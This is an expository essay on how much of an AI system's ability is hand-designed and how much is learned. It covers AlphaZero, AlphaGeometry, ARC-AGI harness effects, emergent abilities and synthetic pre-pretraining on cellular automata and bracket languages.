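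The scaling formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of text would raise the loss. If developers have 30 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.025 with the 2024 constants and 0.059 with the 2022 ones, and a bigger model can't reduce it. Ten times as much text would lower the loss by about 0.014 with the 2024 constants or 0.029 with the 2022 ones, a twofold difference. Neither estimate is reliable at this scale, because the original training runs used at most about 500 billion tokens. Later sections cover generated data and learning from a system's own actions, two ways around the shortage.

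A young child learns from far less data, hearing roughly 50 million tokens. For that amount, the 2024 constants give a data term of 3.18 and a total loss of at least 5.0, however large the model is. At that loss, the typical probability of the correct token is below 1%. A dataset this small is again far outside the range of the original runs, and the formula describes one standard way of training, whereas the best BabyLM entries used others.

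Still, the calculation shows that a learner with less built-in knowledge needs more data. Developers have had enough human text to make up the difference. But built-in knowledge could be much more useful in fields where data is scarce or expensive, such as the study of rare diseases.

### Enough, but not necessarily required

The models of 2026 show that a general learning method with enough data can produce very broad abilities, including solving problems its designers hadn't seen. This is much stronger evidence for learning than anyone had when Lenat began Cyc.

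The success of learning from data doesn't show that learning is the only way. Someone could still find a compact theory of intelligence and write a program from it. Cyc's record makes this look unlikely to succeed, but companies have since put far more money and talent into learning than anyone ever put into hand-coding, so the difference in effort may explain some of the difference in results.

Language models get their knowledge from billions of pages that people wrote for other reasons and that record what people had already discovered through their own experience. Training on these pages got around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A machine that started without that record would have to make the discoveries itself, and the success of language models is little evidence of whether it could.

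## How much of today's learned systems is still designed by hand?

Training determines nearly all the numbers in a modern AI system, but people still write the code that does the training and the code that surrounds the model once it is in use. In this section, "experience" means whatever a system learns from, such as human text, games against itself or generated problems.

| What people write | What it contributes |
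|---|---|
| Architecture | Makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Attention, for example, lets a word depend on any earlier word |
| Training objective | Defines an error, such as giving the next word a low probability |
| Choice of data | Determines which facts and skills are there to learn, and how often they come up |
| Reward checks | Decide what counts as success in reinforcement learning, for example by running tests on a program the model wrote |
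| Tools | Do exact work such as arithmetic, looking things up or running code |
| Harness | Controls what the model sees, what it keeps from earlier steps and how many attempts it gets |

The hand-written code at the core of a language model is very short. Andrej Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains one in about 600 lines, or 24 kilobytes. It can reproduce the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million learned weights, or about 250 megabytes at 16 bits each. The 600 lines rely on large software libraries, and a commercial system needs far more code.

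The length of a handwritten part is a poor guide to its importance. Marcus points out that people must choose how many layers a network has, how fast its weights change and often the order of its training material, and that researchers seldom describe these choices as innate machinery. Researchers can test what a handwritten part contributes by removing it and seeing what changes, as DeepMind did with its Go programs.

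### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1 in March 2016. It had learned from human experts' games before it played against itself, and its inputs included hand-picked features of the position. DeepMind's next programs used less and less human knowledge.

| Program | Human games | Handmade features | Board symmetry | Rules | Tree search |
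|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In Go, if you rotate or reflect the board, the best move rotates or reflects with it, so one position gives eight training examples. Chess doesn't have this symmetry because pawns only move forward.

Tree search is a handwritten procedure for looking ahead. A neural network takes a position and gives a probability, *P*, for each move and an estimate of who will win. For each move, the search records how often it has tried the move, *N*, and the average estimate for the positions that followed, *Q*. It then explores the move with the highest value of

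*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total tries) / (1 + *N*)

where *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried move A eight times and move B once. If A has a *P* of 0.7 and a *Q* of 0.5, it scores 0.73. If B has a *P* of 0.3 and a *Q* of 0.4, it scores 0.85, so the search tries B again. If the next position looks bad, with an estimate of −0.2, B's average drops to 0.1 and its score to 0.42, and the search goes back to A.

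During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for each move. The moves the search tried most were usually much better than the network's first choices, so training adjusted the network to match them and to predict who won the game. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports that AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and after three days won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had the same kind of network and learning algorithm but started by learning from human games and used handmade features, so human knowledge seems to have held it back. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of that knowledge, because Master also kept an older method of judging positions by playing quick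 games to the end.

DeepMind also trained a network only to imitate experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing itself, was beating it within a day of training.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues then used almost identical settings for Go, chess and shogi, training a separate network for each (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In matches of 100 games, their program, AlphaZero, beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game player could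 be both general and strong.

### Was the search innate?

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning from a blank slate. Marcus replied in 2018 that it was evidence for "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with." DeepMind's programmers had written the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board, chosen convolution, and decided which symmetries to use. Each copy of AlphaZero could play only one game, whereas people can learn a new game from its rules or play on a board of a different size.

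AlphaGo Zero's ratings support his point about search. The program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network alone chose its most probable move. By the usual formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 200,000. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion using search, but the network had acquired that strength by copying the results of searches.

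Marcus also noted that DeepMind's earlier Atari system had much less built in. He suspected that it would fail at Go, and thought a program that could play both would probably need more innate machinery than either system had. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, counts against that prediction. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how MuZero learned its own model of each game and used it to plan, whereas AlphaZero had relied on rules supplied by its programmers. MuZero reached top results on Atari and remained superhuman at the board games, but it still used a built-in search procedure, as AlphaZero had.

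A chess model can even play without search once it has been trained. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer by Ruoss and colleagues that played at grandmaster level without looking ahead. But they had trained it to imitate an engine that searches, so its skill still derived from search. Ruoss and colleagues' own paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), says that the strongest chess engines still combine search with a learned way of judging positions.

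The best reply to Marcus is that the search contains no knowledge of Go. It includes no openings, tactics or evaluations of positions, and the same procedure works for chess. Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" names search, along with learning, as a method worth building in. So Marcus is right that AlphaZero wasn't a blank slate, but its built-in parts were mostly the rules and a general way of using them. That is much less than the ten innate elements he proposed for AI, which included causality and representations of objects.

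Board games are an easy case, however, because the rules are exact, nothing is hidden, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Marcus warned that the built-in parts that suffice for such games may not be enough for anything else.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Like Go, mathematics has exact rules, but it has far more possible steps. AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in January 2024, divides the work between a handwritten symbolic engine and a language model.

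Suppose you want to prove that a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, has equal angles at B and C. The engine applies its rules to the given facts but can't find a proof. The language model then suggests an extra point, D, halfway between B and C. The engine can now deduce that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, so the triangles are identical and the angles are equal. If it still couldn't find a proof, the model would suggest another point.

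The engine could not add the point, because its rules only draw conclusions about points already in the diagram. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and nobody has a complete set of rules for choosing a useful one. The model learned to choose by training on about 100 million generated examples, without any human proofs. To make the examples, a program drew random diagrams, the engine deduced everything it could about them, and the program looked for points that a proof needed but the theorem's statement didn't mention.

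The engine solved 14 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by itself, 18 with handwritten rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model. Learning therefore accounts for a large part of the result, but the engine did all the deduction and produced the training data.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. To prove that *n*² + *n* is always even, for instance, its network might suggest treating even and odd *n* separately. Lean checks that this step is valid and returns two smaller problems. A search tries different sequences of steps, much as AlphaZero tries moves. Lean checks whether each step is valid but not whether it is useful. The network learns which steps are useful through reinforcement learning, which makes the steps that led to complete proofs more likely.

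At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, which put them one point below a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported gold-medal scores from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. So a system doesn't need a handwritten logic engine to solve problems at this level. A checker is still valuable for verifying results people want to rely on and for providing a trustworthy reward in training, because it rejects proofs that are convincing but invalid.

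### One model, two harnesses

Changing a model's harness, the code around it, can alter its score dramatically. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of scores on the day OpenAI released the model.

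| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The main difference is memory. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

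OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

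The gap shows that these scores measure a model and its harness together, so a fair comparison between models has to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

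But the 37-point gap doesn't mean that OpenAI's engineers wrote that much intelligence by hand. The adapter uses general features available to any developer working with OpenAI's models, not hints about the games, and it couldn't play without the model. OpenAI also says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something Astra had learned to use. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, but that wouldn't mean their usual skill came from whatever stopped them forgetting.

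Astra still depends on handwritten code. Its weights don't change during a game, so it can keep what it learns only as text or stored reasoning. People decide how that storage works, which no one has to do for animals.

Astra can also write some of this code itself. In another test, people gave it a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. Like Cyc's rules for everyday life, these programs are explicit, symbolic and specific to one domain, but a learned system wrote them.

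### A tiny network with a lot built in

CompressARC, by contrast, gets most of its ability from its designers. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) used it on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of coloured-grid puzzles in the ARC series. Their network has only 76,000 weights, which start out random for every puzzle. It trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, which takes about 20 minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that one ordinary graphics card is enough.

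The method looks for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The description has two parts: the information that goes into the network, and the corrections needed wherever the network's output differs from the known grids. Training reduces their total length. The missing grid has no known answer to compare against, so it needs no corrections, and the network's output there becomes its answer.

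In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes by position, with red for the top, blue for the bottom, green for the right and yellow for the left. With ten possible colours, listing the colours of 300 squares would take about 1,000 bits. A table that assigns a colour to each of the four directions takes about 13 bits, plus some information about where the boxes are. Liao and Gu examined the trained network and found that it had stored such a table, along with the positions of the lines between boxes.

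CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while an ordinary image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. Liao and Gu had built in the assumption that a puzzle's logic stays the same when it is rotated or reflected, its colours are swapped or its examples are reordered. They also wrote special operations, such as shifting a pattern by one square. CompressARC's failures reflect these choices. For example, it can usually continue a pattern for a short distance but not a long one.

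Liao and Gu present this as evidence that intelligence doesn't require massive pretraining. It does show that a good prior can replace a lot of data. But they studied the training puzzles while deciding what to build in, so the network got some indirect benefit from them. The network's assumptions would also be useless for reading a sentence. A program that tried combinations of rules by brute force, with no learning, solved 40% of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so success at these puzzles isn't a sign of general intelligence.

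### Learning rules that nobody wrote

Other researchers are trying to automate the design of the learning procedure itself. In reinforcement learning, people normally write the rule that turns experience into changes in a system's weights. One simple rule makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than expected. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a computer find the rule instead.

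One research team used a second neural network, separate from the agent's own, as the learning rule for game-playing agents. It takes in what an agent did, what it predicted and what reward it got, and outputs targets for the agent to learn from. As many agents learn different games, an automatic procedure makes small changes to the second network that would increase the agents' reward. The resulting rule did better than existing handwritten ones on a standard set of Atari games. It also beat several leading rules on tests that had played no part in its discovery.

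People still chose the games and rewards, designed both networks, and wrote the procedure that improved the second one. Turing's answer about learning machines still applies, because fixed rules at the top govern how the others change. Oh and his colleagues moved those fixed rules up a level. Someone could try to learn that level too, but whatever learned it would need a prior, as every learner does.

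### Tools or foundations?

Marcus and other supporters of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, think the handwritten parts should do more. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, when a professional society for AI researchers surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority said neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence.

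Hybrid systems have also had some good results. The researcher Jiayuan Mao used a neural network to recognize objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while hers needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with only 7,000. Stockfish and AlphaGeometry are also hybrids, and Marcus considers AlphaGo closer to what he was recommending than to an unstructured network.

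Simply connecting the two kinds of system isn't enough. When Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's language, the result looked right at first, but one of its statements had a date touching a blue object. LeCun makes a more basic objection. He argues that symbolic methods are incompatible with how neural networks learn, because training can't improve a logical rule in small steps. AlphaGeometry avoids this difficulty by keeping its symbolic engine outside the network. The network learns from the engine's finished proofs, so training doesn't have to adjust the engine.

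Sutton told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, more handcrafted element is "probably a mistake." A milder answer is that the handcrafted parts are tools, like an accountant's calculator, and aren't the source of the system's general intelligence. In a system called PAL, a language model turns a question into a short Python program, a computer runs it, and the model puts the result into words. If Mary has 74 marbles and loses 38, Python does the subtraction, but the model has to recognize that the problem requires it. Wolfram's system was excellent at arithmetic but lacked that ability.

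This answer fits PAL and Astra much better than AlphaGeometry, whose engine does most of the reasoning and produced the examples from which the model learned what to propose. It is also easy to overuse. If a system failed at every problem without its tools, calling them tools would only be a way to avoid counting them as hand-designed parts. Browning and LeCun similarly dismiss as semantics the claim that a network is a hybrid because people wrote its code.

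Astra's result with the Standard harness is a better test because Astra could not run code there. It still scored 62.7%, and its notes recorded plans such as retracting one mechanism to length 2 and then shortening another to length 1. Mao said in 2025 that she hoped systems would eventually invent their own symbols. Astra's shorthand is a modest example, confined to small games with fixed rules, but nobody designed it or built a separate module to use it.

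## Do general abilities appear only above some size of model or complexity of data?

Nobody designed Astra's shorthand, and language models have gained many other abilities that nobody planned. In the early 2020s, several of these seemed to appear suddenly once a model was large enough. If they did, that would be evidence that intelligence has a threshold of complexity, which neither Legg's theorem nor von Neumann's argument about self-building machines shows. In this section, "experience" means text that people have written, except in the experiment on cellular automata, where it means patterns generated by a simple rule.

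### Abilities that seemed to switch on

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." Under this definition, extrapolating from smaller models' scores would not have predicted the ability. Two of the paper's examples come from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports its scores on arithmetic. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports its scores on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.

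| Weights in GPT-3 | Three-digit addition | MMLU (guessing scores 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | Under 10% | 25.9% |
| 6.7 billion | Under 10% | 24.9% |
| 13 billion | Under 10% | 26.0% |
| 175 billion | 80.2% | 43.9% |

The largest model probably wasn't repeating memorized sums. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17.

A model can fail at a task because it is too small, even when the failure looks like a flaw in its design. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Its developers suspected the network's architecture or its training objective. But Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion weights and none of the major changes they had suggested, later did better than chance.

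Wei and colleagues didn't claim that any ability needs a model of a particular size. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights scored above chance, though two models more than twice as large had scored little better than chance. They suggest that PaLM's better training data may be one reason.

### Sudden scores from gradual gains

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a test question is a ten-digit number, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right independently with probability *p*, it gets the whole number right with probability *p*^10.

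| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |

If each row is a larger model, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the jump look sharper. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would score zero about nine times out of ten, as if it had no skill. Gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the jump. GPT-3, for example, had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion weights.

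Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 models can do arithmetic only above some size. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, scores improved smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that even the small models got answers completely right more often than chance.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under either all-or-nothing marking or multiple-choice marking. Multiple-choice marking, like all-or-nothing marking, can turn a small improvement into a sudden jump. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 30% to 34%, while its probability for the most probable wrong option falls from 34% to 30%, its mark on that question goes from zero to one.

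Part of the jump on MMLU may come from learning to handle a multiple-choice format. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports that a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights beat chance on MMLU only when researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters A to D. The researchers also made up a test in which the model only had to pick the letter next to a given word, which takes no factual knowledge. Of the three sizes they tested, only the largest, with 70 billion weights, beat chance.

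These objections don't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already given partial credit on three tasks and still saw sudden improvement, although they found that small models were making progress that didn't show up in ordinary scores. All-or-nothing marking is also often appropriate. A bank can't use an account number with one wrong digit, so an ability can become useful suddenly even if the underlying skill grew slowly.

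A measure that improves smoothly can also hide changes that people care about. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes asking models of different sizes who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The loss on the correct answers fell smoothly with size. But the smallest models hardly seemed to understand the question, larger ones mostly favoured George Washington for both, and only the largest got both right.

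### Loss matters more than size

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared abilities with training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on different amounts of text from the same collection. Models with the same loss had about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the tests, but stayed at the level of guessing on the other four until the loss fell to about 2.2.

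Those four tests were exam questions and mathematics word problems, each in English and Chinese. On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, so all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain it. But below 2.2 the scores climbed gradually. The 2.2 threshold also depends on the text they used and how they divided it into tokens, so it isn't a general constant.

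A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more data, so a threshold in loss doesn't correspond to a single model size. By the refitted scaling formula, a model with 6 billion weights trained on about 110 billion tokens has the same loss as one with 1.5 billion weights trained on about 1.5 trillion. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment on resuming a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Larger models learned to do this from fewer training examples, but models of different sizes generally learned it at about the same loss.

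Some abilities now require much smaller models than they once did. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 24.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and one with 1.7 billion scored 36.8%. In 2020, GPT-3 with 13 billion weights barely beat guessing on the easier MMLU, though newer training text may contain more questions like these.

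### Sudden changes during training

Even a small network can change abruptly during training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Olsson and colleagues' analysis of 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at in-context learning after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, seeing more of a passage lowered the loss by less than 0.15, which means it raised the typical probability of the correct token by at most 16%.

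Olsson and colleagues linked the change to a simple method for continuing a pattern. If "Mrs Okafor" appears in a passage and "Mrs" appears again later, the network can find what followed the first "Mrs" and predict "Okafor". One layer records which word came before each word, and a later layer uses that record to find the word that followed "Mrs". A one-layer network can't carry out these steps in sequence, so this method does have a minimum size, though it is only two layers.

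*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in miniature models, so they aren't peculiar to large ones.

Sudden changes are compatible with smooth scaling curves. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks learn many separate skills, starting with those they need most often. If a network learned a thousand skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss would fall in a thousand tiny steps that looked like a smooth curve. That would explain both the sudden changes and the smooth curves, but it is still a hypothesis, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

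### Can anyone predict the jumps?

Researchers have had mixed success at predicting when an ability will appear. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined an earlier study and found that scores on individual tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. A task with a clear trend in one experimental setup could have none in another.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes some more promising methods. One group gave smaller models extra training on a task, which changed the point at which the ability appeared, and fitted a formula to that change. Another used a model's loss on one dataset to predict its loss on another, for models trained with up to about twenty times as much computation as those it had measured. To predict a new ability from loss, however, researchers must also know what loss the ability requires.

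Failure at every size tried so far is also a poor guide to whether larger models will fail. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed dozens of tasks on which no model beat chance, including Sudoku, finding checkmate in one move, and Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all of a later set of those puzzles, though the improvement may come from better training as well as greater size.

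### Training on simple and complex patterns

A threshold might also lie in the complexity of the data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, explored this using elementary cellular automata, very simple systems that can produce complicated patterns. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value, which depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2^8, or 256, rules. This is Rule 110:

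| Left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is named after its outputs, 01101110, which is 110 written in binary. If the row starts as 00001, with only 0s on either side, the next rows are 00011, 00111, 01101 and 11111. With a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation.

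Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by what they do to a random starting row. Uniform rules make all the cells the same, and periodic rules settle into repeating patterns. Chaotic rules produce patterns that look random, while complex rules produce irregular structures.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network, with a design adapted from GPT-2, on each of a selection of rules. Its training data consisted of blocks of 60 successive rows, each 100 cells wide, and it learned to predict later rows. They then froze its inner layers and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks, to see whether what it had learned from the automaton was useful elsewhere:

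- An easy reasoning task, in which coloured squares changed colour in a fixed order.
- A hard reasoning task, in which shapes changed colour, rotated and moved at the same time.
- Predicting the next move in chess games between strong players.

On average, networks trained on chaotic or complex rules learned the reasoning tasks faster than those trained on uniform or periodic ones. Complex rules gave the best results in chess, but some chaotic rules, including 105, 146 and 150, gave poor results in chess and on the hard reasoning task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best training data is hard to predict but still has structure, a condition they call the "edge of chaos". They conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

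The order of the rows mattered too. When the researchers shuffled them, the networks took much longer to learn the easy task, and some never reached 80% accuracy.

These results are too narrow to support the conjecture. With enough training, the networks generally became almost perfect at the reasoning tasks, so Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly they reached 80% accuracy. Simple data slowed learning, but there was no level of complexity below which it became impossible. The correlation between complexity and performance was 0.73 on the easy task, but only 0.39 on the hard one and 0.44 in chess, so complexity accounted for about 15% and 19% of the variation in those two. The new layers also learned from examples of each task, including real chess games, so the automata didn't supply the whole ability.

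The evidence that too much complexity is harmful is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the patterns from rules such as 105 and 150 may be too random to predict. But Rule 150 outputs 1 when an odd number of the three cells are 1, and Rule 105 does the opposite. Neural networks often have trouble learning odd-or-even rules, so the models trained on these two may have done badly for that reason instead.

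The researchers measured complexity mainly by how many different substrings a pattern contained, not by Kolmogorov complexity. Every rule fits in eight bits, so a short program can generate any of the patterns from its starting row. A tiny hand-written rule can therefore produce useful training data, but the experiment doesn't show how complex a program must be to become generally intelligent.

### A threshold for learning or for the ability itself?

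The measurements support the view that particular skills appear only past a threshold under particular training conditions, and training loss is a better guide to these thresholds than model size. The measurements don't show a single point at which a model becomes generally intelligent. If different skills appear at different points, a model's range of abilities can grow gradually even if it gains each skill suddenly.

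These studies compare trained networks only with other trained networks, so they don't show that hand-coding fails above some threshold. A program of a few lines can add three-digit numbers perfectly, while GPT-3 needed far more than 13 billion weights to do it reliably. The size at which a network learns a skill is therefore weak evidence of how complex a hand-written program for that skill would have to be.

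## Can designed data replace experience of the world?

People can write a short program that generates data and train a model on that data, which is a middle path between hard-coding a skill and having a program learn it from the world. Zhang and colleagues did this with elementary cellular automata. Others have trained models on generated data before training them on text, a phase called synthetic pre-pretraining. In October 2026, two researchers described a model trained only on generated data. In this section, "experience" means either generated sequences or text that people have written.

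In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) argue for training on designed data because high-quality text may run out by 2028, contains human biases, and mixes knowledge with reasoning. They suspect that text is good training material mainly because of its structure, not its meaning. If so, meaningless sequences with enough structure should teach a model some of the same things, and a program can generate as many of them as needed.

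### Brackets, duplicates and coloured grids

In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues used a language of brackets called *k*-Shuffle Dyck, where *k* is the number of bracket types. Every bracket that opens must eventually close, but brackets of different types may cross, as in this sequence:

( [ ( ] ) )

At each step, the generator opens a new bracket half the time and otherwise closes one that is open. Suppose there are 128 types of bracket and the sequence so far is "( [ (". The next symbol has a 25% chance of being ")" and a 25% chance of being "]". A model that does not track which brackets are open has to spread the 50% chance of a closing bracket over all 128 types, so it gives ")" a probability of only about 0.4%. Training on these sequences therefore rewards a model for using earlier symbols to predict the next one.

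Liangze Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated simple procedures such as copying, sorting and removing duplicates. A sequence for removing duplicates might be:

7 3 7 9 3 | 7 3 9

The numbers after the bar are the ones before it without the repeats, in order of first appearance.

Lee and colleagues used neural cellular automata on a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten colours. At every step, a small neural network sets each cell's next colour based on the current colours of that cell and its eight neighbours. The generator draws new random weights for this network for every sequence instead of training it, so there are vastly more possible rules than the 256 of the elementary automata.

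To turn the grids into a sequence, the generator cuts each one into blocks of two by two cells and replaces each block with a token. If the colours are numbered 0 to 9, a block with 3 and 0 above 7 and 7 could become the token 3077. A sequence might then begin like this:

start 3077 1204 … end start 3071 1254 … end

Each grid takes 36 tokens, plus a start token and an end token. To predict the later grids well, a model must infer the rule from the earlier ones. Some rules soon freeze the grid or make it repeat, so Lee and colleagues compressed each sequence with the program gzip and kept only those that stayed above half their original size.

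### A warm-up on patterns without meaning

Synthetic pre-pretraining usually has three steps:

1. Train a new transformer to predict the next token of the generated sequences.
2. Keep its inner layers, but replace the layers that take in and put out tokens, because text has a different vocabulary.
3. Train the whole network on text in the normal way.

Lee and colleagues measured the result by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical probability a model gives the correct token. A model that typically gives the correct token a 5% probability has a perplexity of 20. Lowering the perplexity by 6%, to 18.8, would raise that probability to about 5.3%.

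After a warm-up on only 164 million automaton tokens, models with 1.6 billion and 3 billion weights had 4% to 6% lower perplexity on web text, mathematics and code than models trained without it. They reached those models' final perplexity with up to 1.6 times less data. The effect on reasoning tests was smaller. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

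Simpler automata were better preparation for code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers.

Starting training on the 164 million automaton tokens also worked better than starting on 1.6 billion tokens of real text. It is hard to see why coloured grids would prepare a model for English better than English does, unless the comparison was flawed.

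### Gains in models of up to 7 billion weights

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit lasts in larger models with longer training. They trained models of three sizes on about a billion tokens of *k*-Shuffle Dyck and then on 21 billion tokens from one of four text collections. They then scored the models on ten benchmarks, including reading comprehension, science questions and common sense.

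| Weights | Average change after brackets | Average change after an equal amount of extra text |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | +0.8 points | −0.2 |
| 1 billion | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 billion | +1.3 | +0.2 |

The gains also lasted through longer training. A model with 3 billion weights was still 1.2 points ahead after 100 billion tokens of Marin, a mostly web-based mixture. One with 7 billion weights was ahead at every checkpoint, though by only 0.6 points on average.

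The warm-up reportedly saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. On Marin, the 3-billion-weight model with the warm-up scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the one without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. That 0.3-point lead is smaller than the 0.5 points by which the average for ordinary models varied between repeated runs with less training. The saving was also smaller on C4, a collection of plain web text, where the model with the warm-up scored 55.2 after 63 billion tokens, below the ordinary model's 55.9 after 84 billion.

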